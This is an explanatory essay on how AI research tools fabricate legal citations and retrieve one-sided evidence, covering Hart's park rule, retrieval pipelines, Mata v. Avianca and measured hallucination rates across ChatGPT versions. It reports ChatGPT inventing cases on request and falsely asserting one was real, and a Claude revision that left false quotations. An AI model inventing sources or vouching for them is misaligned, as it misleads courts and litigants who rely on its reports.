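# One-sided retrieval and invented sources when AI systems research what a text means

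## What interpretive evidence is and how AI systems gather it

Interpretive evidence is material that people use to show what a text means. In law it includes earlier court decisions, dictionary definitions, records of how a legislature drafted a statute, data on how people use a word, and commentary from the officials who apply a rule. Lawyers, judges, agencies and members of the public now ask AI systems to find such material. The systems answer quickly, in fluent prose with citations, but their answers go wrong in two main ways. Some cite sources that do not exist or do not support the point. Others cite real sources but take them mostly from one side of the question, such as the side the user's wording suggested. Most of what researchers know about both problems comes from law, because anyone can look up a court decision and judges put the failures on record.

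### A rule that does not settle its own application

The standard example of a text that needs outside evidence comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart said the rule plainly covers a car, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that Hart meant a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), thought this conceded too little. He asked about a Second World War truck that a city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded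 that a rule's language never determines a legal outcome by itself.

Suppose a warden stops a woman at the park gate because she is riding an electric bicycle, one whose motor helps only while she pedals. Rereading the rule "no vehicles in the park" will not settle whether she may enter. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that a bicycle falls within the linguistic meaning of "vehicle" without any doubt, and that Hart hesitated only because he knew that some parks are for quiet walks and others for more active use. If that is correct, a dictionary can establish that a bicycle is a vehicle, but not whether the rule bans bicycles from this park. Whoever decides the dispute will want a definition from elsewhere in the city's code, an earlier ruling, a record of what worried the council when it passed the rule, or evidence of how wardens have treated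 bicycles.

### The kinds of evidence and their weight

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for members of the United States Congress, opens with the same park rule and sorts the tools judges use into five groups. It treats precedent separately because courts rely on earlier decisions in every kind of case. The table adds precedent to the five groups and applies each kind of evidence to the bicycle.

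| Kind of evidence | Where an interpreter finds it | What it could show about the e-bike |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Dictionaries, books, databases of real usage, surveys | Whether people call an e-bike a vehicle |
| Statutory context | Definitions and other sections of the same law | Whether the code treats "vehicles" and "bicycles" as separate classes |
| Canons of construction | Presumptions about how to read statutes, such as the presumption that every clause has some effect | Whether a separate rule on bicycle parking inside the park would be pointless if no bicycle could enter |
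| Legislative history | Committee reports, debates, earlier drafts | Whether the council was worried about engines or about crowded paths |
| Implementation | Agency guidance, past enforcement, practical consequences | Whether wardens have let bicycles through |
| Precedent | Court decisions on the same or similar wording | Whether a judge has already answered the question |

These sources carry different weight. Lawyers call a source an authority if an interpreter must or may rely on it, and the main examples are statutes and court decisions. A precedent binds a court when it comes from a higher court in the same system. If New York's highest court rules on what "vehicle" means in a New York law, trial judges in New York must follow that ruling. A judge in Wisconsin may find its reasoning helpful or may ignore it, so lawyers call the ruling persuasive there.

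Opinions within a single decision also differ in rank. The majority opinion sets out the ruling, while a dissent explains why a judge who lost the vote would have decided otherwise and has no binding force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a passage from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in a 1993 case about what it means to "use" a firearm. Scalia wrote that someone who asks whether you use a cane is not asking whether your grandfather's walking stick is on display in the hall. The majority held that trading a gun for drugs counts as using it, so a memorandum that quoted the cane passage as the Court's holding would report the opposite of what the Court decided.

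Drafting history generally ranks below the text, because the text is what the legislature enacted, but how far below is disputed. Textualists hold that judges should keep mainly to the enacted words and use legislative history sparingly. Purposivists give more weight to the law's aim and treat the legislature's own records as good evidence of it. Among those who use the records, a committee report usually counts for more than a speech by a member who did not sponsor the bill. Whether judges consult the history can change the result. In a 2017 Supreme Court case that the Congressional Research Service discusses, the majority found the text clear and declined to consider the history, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, drew on both the history and later practice and reached the opposite conclusion.

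There is no agreed formula for adding up interpretive evidence, so it would be unfair to blame an AI system for lacking one. But a reader can reasonably expect a researcher to say what kind of source each item is, and to find and report counter-evidence, meaning sources that weigh against the reading the research started from. Lawyers use the term "adverse authority" for a legal authority that counts against the researcher's own side.

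### From a request to a cited answer

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns patterns from a very large body of writing, but this training does not give it a library of court decisions to look up. When a user asks it for a case, it can produce party names, a court, a volume and a page number in the correct form whether or not the case exists. An invented case is an example of "hallucination", which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) defines in the usual way as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material.

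In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments, and adds passages from the results to the user's question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. A search agent, by contrast, is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop searching.

Some judges have instead used language models as evidence in their own right. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed the answer in his opinion. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Prompting from the bench*. They took 138 scenarios about insurance coverage, put each question in nine forms (reversing "yes or no", for example, or adding a negation) and ran them on 14 openly available models and GPT-4. Slight changes of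 format could lead to very different conclusions. The models did not search for anything, so the experiment does not measure retrieval, but it suggests caution about any step of a search that requires a model to read a question and make a judgment.

Suppose a user writes, "Find authority that e-bikes are vehicles and so barred from the park." The request has a framing, a conclusion that its wording takes for granted. A search agent first turns the request into a query, perhaps "e-bike motor vehicle park prohibited", which carries that conclusion into the search terms. Another user's request might have become "electric bicycle not a vehicle exemption", and a neutral one "definition of vehicle bicycle park rules". Writing the query is the earliest step that can lead to one-sided retrieval, the selection of sources that favours one reading more than the available evidence does.

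The search engine then ranks documents by how well their words or meaning match the query. A closer match doesn't necessarily carry more legal weight, so a news story about a ban can rank above the statute that defines the disputed term. A ruling for the other side that uses the terms "cycles" and "exemptions" can end up on a page of results that the agent never requests. Ranking can therefore amplify a bias in the query. It can also add bias if the advocates of one reading have published more.

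Next the agent opens some of the results. Reading only part of a legal code is risky because legislatures scatter definitions and exceptions across it. In *Micromobility Vehicles in the Park*, Smith describes how Oregon treats "electric personal assistive mobility devices", in effect Segways. The device is a vehicle, with exceptions, and is not a motor vehicle, again with exceptions. An agent that opened only the definition would quote it accurately but get the rule wrong. The agent may also miss counter-evidence if it stops once it has three sources for the conclusion in the request.

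The model must then weigh binding authority against persuasive authority, majority opinions against dissents, and current law against repealed law. RAG systems commonly cut documents into short passages, and a passage from the middle of a dissent can look exactly like one from a majority opinion. Mistakes at this step often produce unsupported citations, which cite a real source for a statement it does not support. According to Smith, Wisconsin law classes an electric bicycle as a "vehicle" but not as a "motor vehicle". An answer that cited the Wisconsin statute for the claim that an e-bike is not a vehicle would misstate a real law.

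The retrieved passages guide what the model writes but do not fully control it, and the model can fill a gap from patterns in its training. It can then produce a fabricated authority, which is a cited source, or a quotation from one, that does not exist. In the best-known early case, recounted by Corbo, a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief that contained more than half a dozen non-existent precedents. The court rejected the brief, and judges have since sanctioned other lawyers for similar filings. Fabrication can easily happen when the search results leave a gap. The system should then abstain by saying that it found no suitable source, instead of offering the nearest one.

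Finally, the system attaches citations to its sentences, which is the second point where unsupported citations can enter. It may cite only one of the two documents a sentence draws on, or cite the state's traffic code for a claim about the city's park rule.

Readers need different ways to catch each failure. They can catch a fabricated case by looking up the reference, but they can catch an unsupported citation only by opening the source and comparing it with the claim. A reader who does both can still miss one-sided retrieval, because the problem is that the answer omits relevant documents.

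### Genuine citations and a misleading answer

The bicycle example shows how this happens with real sources. Suppose a New York City park had posted Hart's rule word for word in 2021, and a user asked for authority that an e-bike is a vehicle. A search could have produced the following answer.

The United States Code defines "vehicle" to include every contrivance capable of serving as transport on land. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, offered this definition as the end of the debate. Wisconsin classifies electric bicycles as vehicles, and the City of Portland's park code lists electric-assisted bicycles among "motorized wheeled vehicles". Streetsblog NYC's *The Parks Department's E-Bike Policy Is Not Consistent With State Law* (2021) reports that New York's Parks Department told a rider that its ban on motor vehicles covers all e-bikes because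 its definition includes any "vehicle propelled by a motor".

All four sources are real, and each supports the statement it is cited for. But another user who asked on the same day for authority that an e-bike is not a vehicle could have received an equally well-sourced reply. Smith notes that New York state law does not count a bicycle as a "vehicle". The state legalised e-bikes in 2020 and does not treat pedal-assist models as motor vehicles, according to the same article that reports the Parks Department's position. A National Park Service rule that took effect in December 2020 defines "electric bicycle" as a separate term and lets park superintendents admit e-bikes. Hart listed bicycles among the doubtful cases.

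The first answer is weaker than its four citations suggest. The definition in the United States Code is for reading acts of Congress, and the laws of Wisconsin and Portland do not apply in New York, so these three citations are analogies at best. The fourth citation is local, but it conflicts with a state statute that the answer omits. The second answer is also misleading. The National Park Service's rule governs federal land, a definition in a state traffic code does not automatically control a city's park rule, and the answer omits that the department in charge of the parks took the opposite view. A useful reply to either user would have started with the conflict between the Parks Department and state law and kept the rest as background.

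An answer is one-sided when it misrepresents the balance of the available evidence. It does not need to give each side equal space. If nine in ten good sources support one reading, an accurate answer will favor that reading. One-sidedness is therefore harder to measure than a fabricated case, because measuring it requires an independent account of the available evidence.

### Selective use of sources before AI

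People interpreting texts chose convenient sources long before they had software to do it with. Judge Harold Leventhal compared using legislative history to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends", a remark the Congressional Research Service repeats. So many people contribute to a bill's record that it often contains support for both readings.

In *Oasis or Mirage* (2013), Brudney and Baum examined how United States Supreme Court justices use dictionaries, which look like a more neutral source. They studied nearly 150 opinions from 1986 to 2011 in criminal, labour and business law. The Court cited dictionaries in 3.3 percent of its decisions in the five years before 1986, and in 33.7 percent of its decisions in those three fields in the 2008 to 2010 terms. The justices nearly always cited only one or two dictionaries for a word. They had favourites, such as Black's Law Dictionary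 for Justice Clarence Thomas, but often used others, and they were inconsistent about whether to use an edition from the year of the statute or the year of the lawsuit. In a sample of briefs from one-seventh of the cases that cited dictionaries, the parties generally offered more dictionaries and definitions than the majority opinions used, and the majorities often defined words that no brief had mentioned.

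Brudney and Baum infer that the justices mainly use dictionaries to support conclusions they have already reached, and call this "casual" opportunism. The pattern fits that inference, although opinions and briefs cannot show whether a judge reached a conclusion before consulting a dictionary. The selection was not plainly partisan, since liberal and conservative justices cited dictionaries at similar rates, and citing one made no significant difference to the ideological direction of results.

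Corbo describes the risk that a lawyer or judge will rework a prompt until a language model gives the answer they prefer, much as some already look for the definition that suits them. Someone who asks a search agent one loaded question in good faith sees only one set of sources, whereas the lawyer or judge has seen the results of earlier prompts and can compare them.

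## Four views of where the fault lies

When an invented case turns up in a court filing, people disagree about what should have stopped it. Judges mostly blame the lawyer who signed the filing without reading the case. Many others expect the errors to fade as the tools improve. Three researchers at Princeton University think the errors will last, and they want separate checks on finished documents and free access to the law for whoever runs those checks. Two law professors argue more broadly that interpreting a text takes judgment throughout, and that people who pass the work to a machine only move the judgment somewhere harder to see.

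### Whoever cites a source must read it

The rule that judges quote most often comes from *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 decision of the Second Circuit, a United States federal appeals court. *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reprints the main passages. A lawyer's reply brief cited only two court decisions, and ChatGPT had invented one of them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The judges wrote that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. They could think of no other way to make sure that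 an argument has a basis in law.

The lawyer had suggested that the court warn the profession about the new technology. The judges acknowledged that several courts had adopted or proposed special rules on AI, but thought a licensed lawyer needed no such rule to know that her submissions must be accurate. On this reasoning, a lawyer who takes a citation from a chatbot has the same duty as one who takes it from a textbook or an opponent's brief.

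In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied the rule to a lawyer who kept filing false citations after she had warned him. He told her that he sometimes confirmed a case by finding other decisions that cited it. Failla agreed that careful researchers read what later courts say about a case, but she called reading the case itself "indispensable", because a later decision shows only what another court thought the case said. She added that he should not have cited anything he could not verify, even if the reason was that he could not get hold of the source. Leaving out such a citation is the human equivalent of a search system abstaining.

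Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeals court and advises the American Bar Association on AI, told the news agency AFP, "Just do your job and read the cases," as reported in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He holds judges to the same duty and thinks their mistakes do more harm, because a court can punish a lawyer or throw out a filing, but a judge's mistake "becomes the law," as he says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

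None of these judges wants lawyers to give up AI. Failla wrote that she does not oppose its use in research and writing, and a practice rule from her court, the Southern District of New York, allows ChatGPT but warns against "unqualified reliance" on it. Judges also accept some help with checking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a court that discussed Quick Check, a tool on the legal database Westlaw that lists the authorities cited in an uploaded brief. The court took the tool as proof that lawyers can meet their duty efficiently, but declined to endorse it as a substitute for traditional checking. The court had looked up and read the key cases itself.

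One advantage of the duty to read is that it falls on a person whom a court can identify and punish. But the rule in *Park* covers only the authorities a lawyer relies on, so following it would not have turned up the state statute that the first e-bike answer left out. Following the rule also requires legal training, enough time and access to the sources, and many people who use AI for legal research lack all three.

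### Stronger models and retrieved documents

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe in *Who Checks the Citations?* a "prevailing argument" that invented citations are a temporary problem, because newer models will hallucinate less and well-publicised sanctions will make users more careful. They reject this argument, but there are good reasons to expect newer models to hallucinate less. Coan and Surden (2025) give several of them in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, although their own thesis is different.

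Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, who teach law at the universities of Arizona and Colorado, point to how quickly the models are improving. Early ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was prone to hallucination. When they wrote in mid-2024, they saw significant improvement and expected accuracy to rise dramatically in later models. They had also met users who dismissed the technology after a poor session, unaware that they had used a weaker, free model. Their first practical advice is therefore to use the most advanced model available.

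They also stress the material a model is given to answer from, whether the user uploads a statute or the system retrieves documents. They write that such material can greatly improve an answer's reliability, and they cite Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel as products that draw on a legal publisher's own collection. The argument is easy to follow for fabrication, because a model given the court's judgment can copy the case name and link to the page, and the reader can check the link in seconds.

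Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court filings with AI errors that supports this less than it seems to. According to The Straits Times, the filers had most often used mainstream chatbots, above all ChatGPT, and his data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable, though they make errors too. But ChatGPT would also appear often in the database if far more people used it, so the database cannot give an error rate for any tool.

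Retrieval also depends on the quality of the collection. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how, in June 2023, a New York judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and its main competitor, Lexis, added the full text of the fake opinion to their collections and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within days, the companies replaced the text with a picture of the page. Both now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented authorities. A legal publisher has editors who can make such corrections, but a search agent on the open web has to rely on whatever each site has posted.

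The companies that sell these tools do not claim that lawyers can stop checking. Zach Warren (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says that attorneys must check all facts and citations before they file a document, as they always have. Coan and Surden likewise tell users to check direct quotations and citations scrupulously, and they warn that added context "is not a panacea". For example, if a prompt mentions originalism, which reads the Constitution by the meaning its words had when they were adopted, as one method among several, the model may give a more originalist answer just because the word is there.

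### Separate checks and open sources

Liu and colleagues do not think better models will solve the problem. They present evidence about error rates, but they also argue that checking would take more work even if the rates fell. Newer models put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 25 and lawyers file ten briefs with ten citations each. Those briefs will contain about four invented citations. If the rate halves but each brief grows to 30 citations, the ten briefs will contain about six, and someone will have to check 300 citations instead of 100.

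Cheaper drafting may also lead to more filings. Liu and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang, who compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If the people filing these documents do not check them, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to.

They conclude that verification should be a separate task with its own tools. A case in Louisiana in May 2026, also reported by The Straits Times, shows the danger of combining verification with drafting. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a brief that a lawyer had drafted with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge found seven quotations that were still false or misrepresented. Liu and colleagues favour checkers that compare the finished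 document with outside sources and need no access to the system that wrote it. A court could run such a checker on any filing, including one written by a person.

Separate software does not help much if nobody looks at the result. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review. Failla did not find his account coherent, and added that even if she believed all of it, he would have broken Rule 11 because he had not read the cases.

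A human or automated checker also needs a source to check citations against. American court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues point out that no free central service holds them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a query. CourtListener, a free collection run by a nonprofit, has gaps and does not show whether later courts have overruled a decision. Free copies sometimes lack the official page numbers because those come from commercial publishers' editions. In Canada, a nonprofit called CanLII offers free access to judgments from every jurisdiction, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

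This part of the argument appears to conflict with Failla's opinion. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* had complained that not everyone can get into the "walled gardens" of Westlaw and Lexis. Failla called this technically true but a red herring. Other briefs in the lawsuit, including one of his own, had correctly cited the case he should have used, a published decision of New York's highest court. He had also admitted that he could use both databases at a bar association library. Her answer is convincing for that lawyer but much less so for people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues think these litigants are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have a subscription. If courts keep raising penalties without giving them a way to check, Liu and colleagues expect that some will stop using AI altogether, while those who can pay for the databases keep using it.

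Liu and colleagues still leave responsibility with people. They want courts to teach self-represented litigants how to verify citations, and they present automated checkers as a way to flag errors for lawyers before filing and for clerks afterwards. But a citation checker, like the duty to read, covers only the sources a document cites.

### Judgment in the choice of evidence

Coan and Surden argue that using a language model to interpret a constitution moves the choices about values but does not remove them. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". A judge must decide, for example, whether original meaning should prevail over later precedent, and what to do when the original meaning is unclear. People have long hoped that a neutral method would make these choices unnecessary, and a language model can seem to offer one because it answers fluently and has no political ambition.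 Coan and Surden argue that some of the choices instead go into the wording of the prompt, some into the selection of a model, and some into the model's training, where even experts cannot fully trace them.

Coan and Surden (2024) illustrate this in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* with the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two chatbots whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home uninvited. ChatGPT said no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said yes because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from government intrusion. Coan and Surden regard neither answer as simply wrong. Human judges also disagree about whether to follow a law's wording or its purpose, but they usually know they are making a choice. A judge who consulted only one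 chatbot might mistake its interpretation for a fact about the law.

Coan and Surden also argue that older methods, including dictionaries, historical surveys and corpus linguistics (the study of word use in large collections of text), still leave officials to choose among sources, definitions and contexts. They class research assistance among the modest uses of AI, which in their view raise no difficult theoretical questions so long as users take care. They do not claim that nobody can hand over the search for evidence without handing over judgment, though their point about older methods comes close to implying it.

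There is still a fair case for taking the step, at least in part. Suppose the park warden asks a search agent for evidence of what "vehicle" means in the park rule. If the agent returns three dictionary definitions and stops, it has in effect followed the textualists. If it also looks at the council's debates and the wardens' past practice, it has moved towards the purposivists. The warden asked for neither approach and may not notice which one she got. Other requests leave much less room for choice. If she asks for the definition of "vehicle" in the city's traffic code, there is one right document, and any competent assistant can fetch it. The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended requests and hardly applies to simple look-ups.

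Coan and Surden say they are not arguing against AI in legal decision-making. Human judges have biases of their own, so they ask whether a person or a machine does a given task better. They think models can summarise briefs, identify precedents and test a judge's reasoning against counterarguments, and that many constitutional questions have fairly clear answers. They advise users to phrase each question in several ways and to ask for competing perspectives. This advice assumes that a careful user can uncover at least some of the hidden choices.

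Purushothama and colleagues object more specifically to using a model's answer as evidence of ordinary meaning. They say the answer should at least stay the same when only the form of the question changes, and match what ordinary readers think. They also doubt that a model's answers reflect how people use a word, and suggest that the model is more probably imitating what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions.

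### The case for models as one aid among several

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, has made the best-known argument for consulting language models about meaning. He made it in two concurrences, separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the court's result, so neither binds other judges. The first came in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the "landscaping" case about the installation of an in-ground trampoline. As Purushothama and colleagues recount, Newsom reasoned that models learn from a vast range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words. In a passage quoted by Kieffaber (2026), he cautiously concluded that language models "have promise" and that it no longer seemed ridiculous to think ChatGPT might offer something useful about everyday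 meaning.

The second concurrence, in *United States v. Deleon*, concerned whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. In it, Newsom gave models a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, to help "triangulate" ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues read this as a retreat from his earlier emphasis on the amount of training data.

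The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman defend the practice by comparing it with the alternatives. According to Purushothama and colleagues, they argue that a model need not be perfectly accurate to be useful, so long as it is harder to misuse than the tools lawyers have now, and that it could be a cheap and consistent guide to how people understand words. The history of dictionaries in the Supreme Court makes this a serious argument, because if justices already pick the dictionary that suits them, even a mediocre new source could be an improvement.

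A judge who uses a model as one of several aids still decides how much weight its answer deserves, which partly answers the conservation argument. But if the model mostly repeats what dictionaries and textbooks say, its agreement with a dictionary adds little, and a judge who counts the two as separate evidence will be too confident. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student article on the two concurrences, takes a middle position. It argues that practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now, but it predicts that the practice will spread anyway and recommends ways to improve it.

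### The questions of fact between them

Nobody in this debate defends citing a case without reading it or wants to ban AI from legal research. Much of the remaining disagreement is about five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Do better models and retrieval end fabrication?** Those who expect the tools to improve say that they will remove most invented citations. Liu and colleagues say that they will not, and that the burden of checking would grow even if error rates fell.
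2. **Does the search follow the user's framing?** Coan and Surden argue that the wording of a prompt shapes a model's answer. It is a further question whether the wording also shapes which documents a search agent fetches.
3. **Can sources be verified by machine?** The proposal for separate checking depends on it. Looking up whether a case exists is the easy part, and judging whether the case supports a statement comes much closer to the reading that Failla requires of lawyers.
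4. **Can one-sided retrieval be measured and corrected?** If every selection of evidence reflects a view about interpretation, there may be no neutral set of sources to compare it with. It may still be possible to ask a question from both sides and see whether the sources change.
5. **Do duties and sanctions on human readers suffice?** The judges rely on them, while Liu and colleagues call sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. Counting sanctions cannot settle the matter, because, as UNC Law Library points out, the record contains only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

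## Do better models and retrieval end fabrication?

The free ChatGPT models of late 2025 invented far fewer court decisions than those of late 2023, but the decline was not steady. Legal research tools that search real collections still get the law wrong.

### How a model writes a citation with no source behind it

American lawyers cite court decisions in a fixed format. Liu and colleagues break down an example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The citation starts with the names of the two sides, followed by the volume number, 997, and "F.2d", the abbreviation for the second series of the Federal Reporter, a set of printed law reports. The decision starts on page 762, and the passage that supports the lawyer's point is on page 767. The brackets give the court (the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit) and the year. All these parts have to agree, since one wrong digit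 leads to a different case or to nothing.

Because a language model predicts likely text instead of looking cases up, it can fill in every part of a case citation even when the decision doesn't exist. Asked for an appeals court decision on a narrow point of aviation law, it may write a surname, "v." and the name of an airline, then add a plausible volume, series, page, court and year.

Models usually cite famous cases correctly. *Brown v. Board of Education* appears with the same volume and page in so many texts that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. A decision that few later courts have mentioned gives the model much less text to learn from, and the model may give it another case's volume and page.

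The model could still admit that it does not know, but it so often guesses instead. According to Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), hallucination arises because no model can perfectly tell valid statements from invalid ones, and it persists because training and evaluation reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct citation and nothing for either a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and an admission earns none, so any guess that might be right raises the average score. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the average score only when the answer is more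 than 90 percent likely to be right. Legal work resembles the test with the heavy penalty, because an invented case can harm a lawyer far more than an extra hour in the library.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known fabrication arose from a dispute about how to read a treaty. As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in July 2020, while the airline was in bankruptcy and protected by the automatic stay, the American rule that halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, Mata dropped the first suit and filed a new one in February 2022.

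The new suit came about five months too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Under Article 35, the right to damages "shall be extinguished" unless the passenger sues within two years of arrival. Mata's lawyers argued that the stay had paused the two-year period, an effect called tolling. They also relied on New York's three-year limit for such claims, as shown in LawNext's *Mata v Avianca example OCR* (2025), a copy of their brief. Castel rejected that second argument because the treaty overrides state law.

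A court may sometimes toll, or pause, the deadline in Article 35 out of fairness if it is an ordinary deadline, but not if suing in time is a condition of having any claim at all. The word "extinguished" points towards the second reading, and so did the precedents. In the 1998 case *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*, the Second Circuit considered nearly identical wording in an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention, and held that the time limit was a condition of suing because the treaty itself creates the right to sue.

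A trial judge in the Eastern District of New York had already decided almost exactly Mata's question. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger argued that American Airlines' bankruptcy had extended his time to sue under the Montreal Convention, and the judge ruled that it had not. According to Castel, she also relied on the treaty's purpose, since local rules on pausing the clock could undermine a system that its members wanted to be uniform. *Ireland* came from another trial court and did not bind Castel, but he found it persuasive and dismissed Mata's claim. Mata's lawyers could still have honestly argued that *Fishman* interpreted an older treaty and did not settle what happens in a bankruptcy, and that *Ireland* was wrong.

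In a second opinion from the same day, also titled *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge described how the lawyers had done their research. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, practised in state courts, and his firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine". His first prompt told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention. ChatGPT replied, without citing any cases, that the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, then said that a bankruptcy filing pauses the time limit.

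Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and to "show me more cases". Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether a court had rejected the argument.

The main invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, gave the brief the appeals court decision it lacked, one that discussed tolling under the Montreal Convention during a bankruptcy. A careful reader would have noticed that its facts were inconsistent. It began as a claim by a widow or other relative over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. The passenger filed for one kind of bankruptcy but was later described as being in another. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

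Many parts of the fake opinion were real, however. Two of the three judges it named do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third sits on a different appeals court. UNC Law Library notes that a real 2008 case, on an unrelated matter, is called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. The fake opinion cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. The Supreme Court did decide a *Zicherman* case, but it is in volume 516 of a different series. The opinion also cited *In re BDC 56 LLC* at volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, while the real case of that name is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter. Two matching volume numbers are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect from a system that continues familiar text in familiar ways.

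Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, had the volume, page, court and year of a real decision with a different name, so anyone who searched by number would have found a real opinion from the correct court. The brief also cited some real cases, but Castel found that nearly all of them failed to support the point.

Schwartz admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and Lexis. That answer was no more reliable than the citation, because the model produced both in the same way. Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm.

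The request helped cause the fabrication. Schwartz wanted federal decisions in which a bankruptcy had stopped the treaty's time limit from running, and Avianca's lawyers told the court that he had cited no existing authority for that position. A useful assistant would have said that it had found no such decisions, and would have mentioned *Ireland*. A more capable model can still fail on such a request if it always supplies a case when asked for one.

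### Invention rates across model generations

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) was an early large measurement of how often general-purpose models hallucinate on legal queries. According to Demir, they did so on at least 58 percent of them. One task gave a model the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding, so the figure includes misstatements of real law and is not a rate of invented cases.

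"At least" is needed because the labels for that task came from asking a model twice and looking for contradictions, which misses any mistake the model makes both times. Liu and colleagues later took 300 of the answers, deliberately favouring ones with a clean label, and compared each with the decision on Westlaw. The original labels had cleared 115 of them, but only 42 were correct.

Liu and colleagues measured invention directly, using prompts they reconstructed from court filings that contained AI errors. Each prompt could have produced such errors. One was a request for an objection to a judge's refusal to waive court fees. It included details of the litigant's finances and the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection." The team gave 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default in the free version, which people without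 lawyers are likely to use. The team looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page.

By this count, GPT-3.5 invented about 25 percent of its citations, and the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23 percent. The rate then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, the last model tested, and this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). GPT-5.1's rate is still almost three-quarters lower than GPT-3.5's, but the trend up to 2024 suggested that the problem would be nearly over by now.

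Small error rates add up over a long document. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have about a 31 percent chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate, and about an 87 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, so the true chances are likely lower. But the newer models cited more cases per document, which raises the chance that a document contains an invented one.

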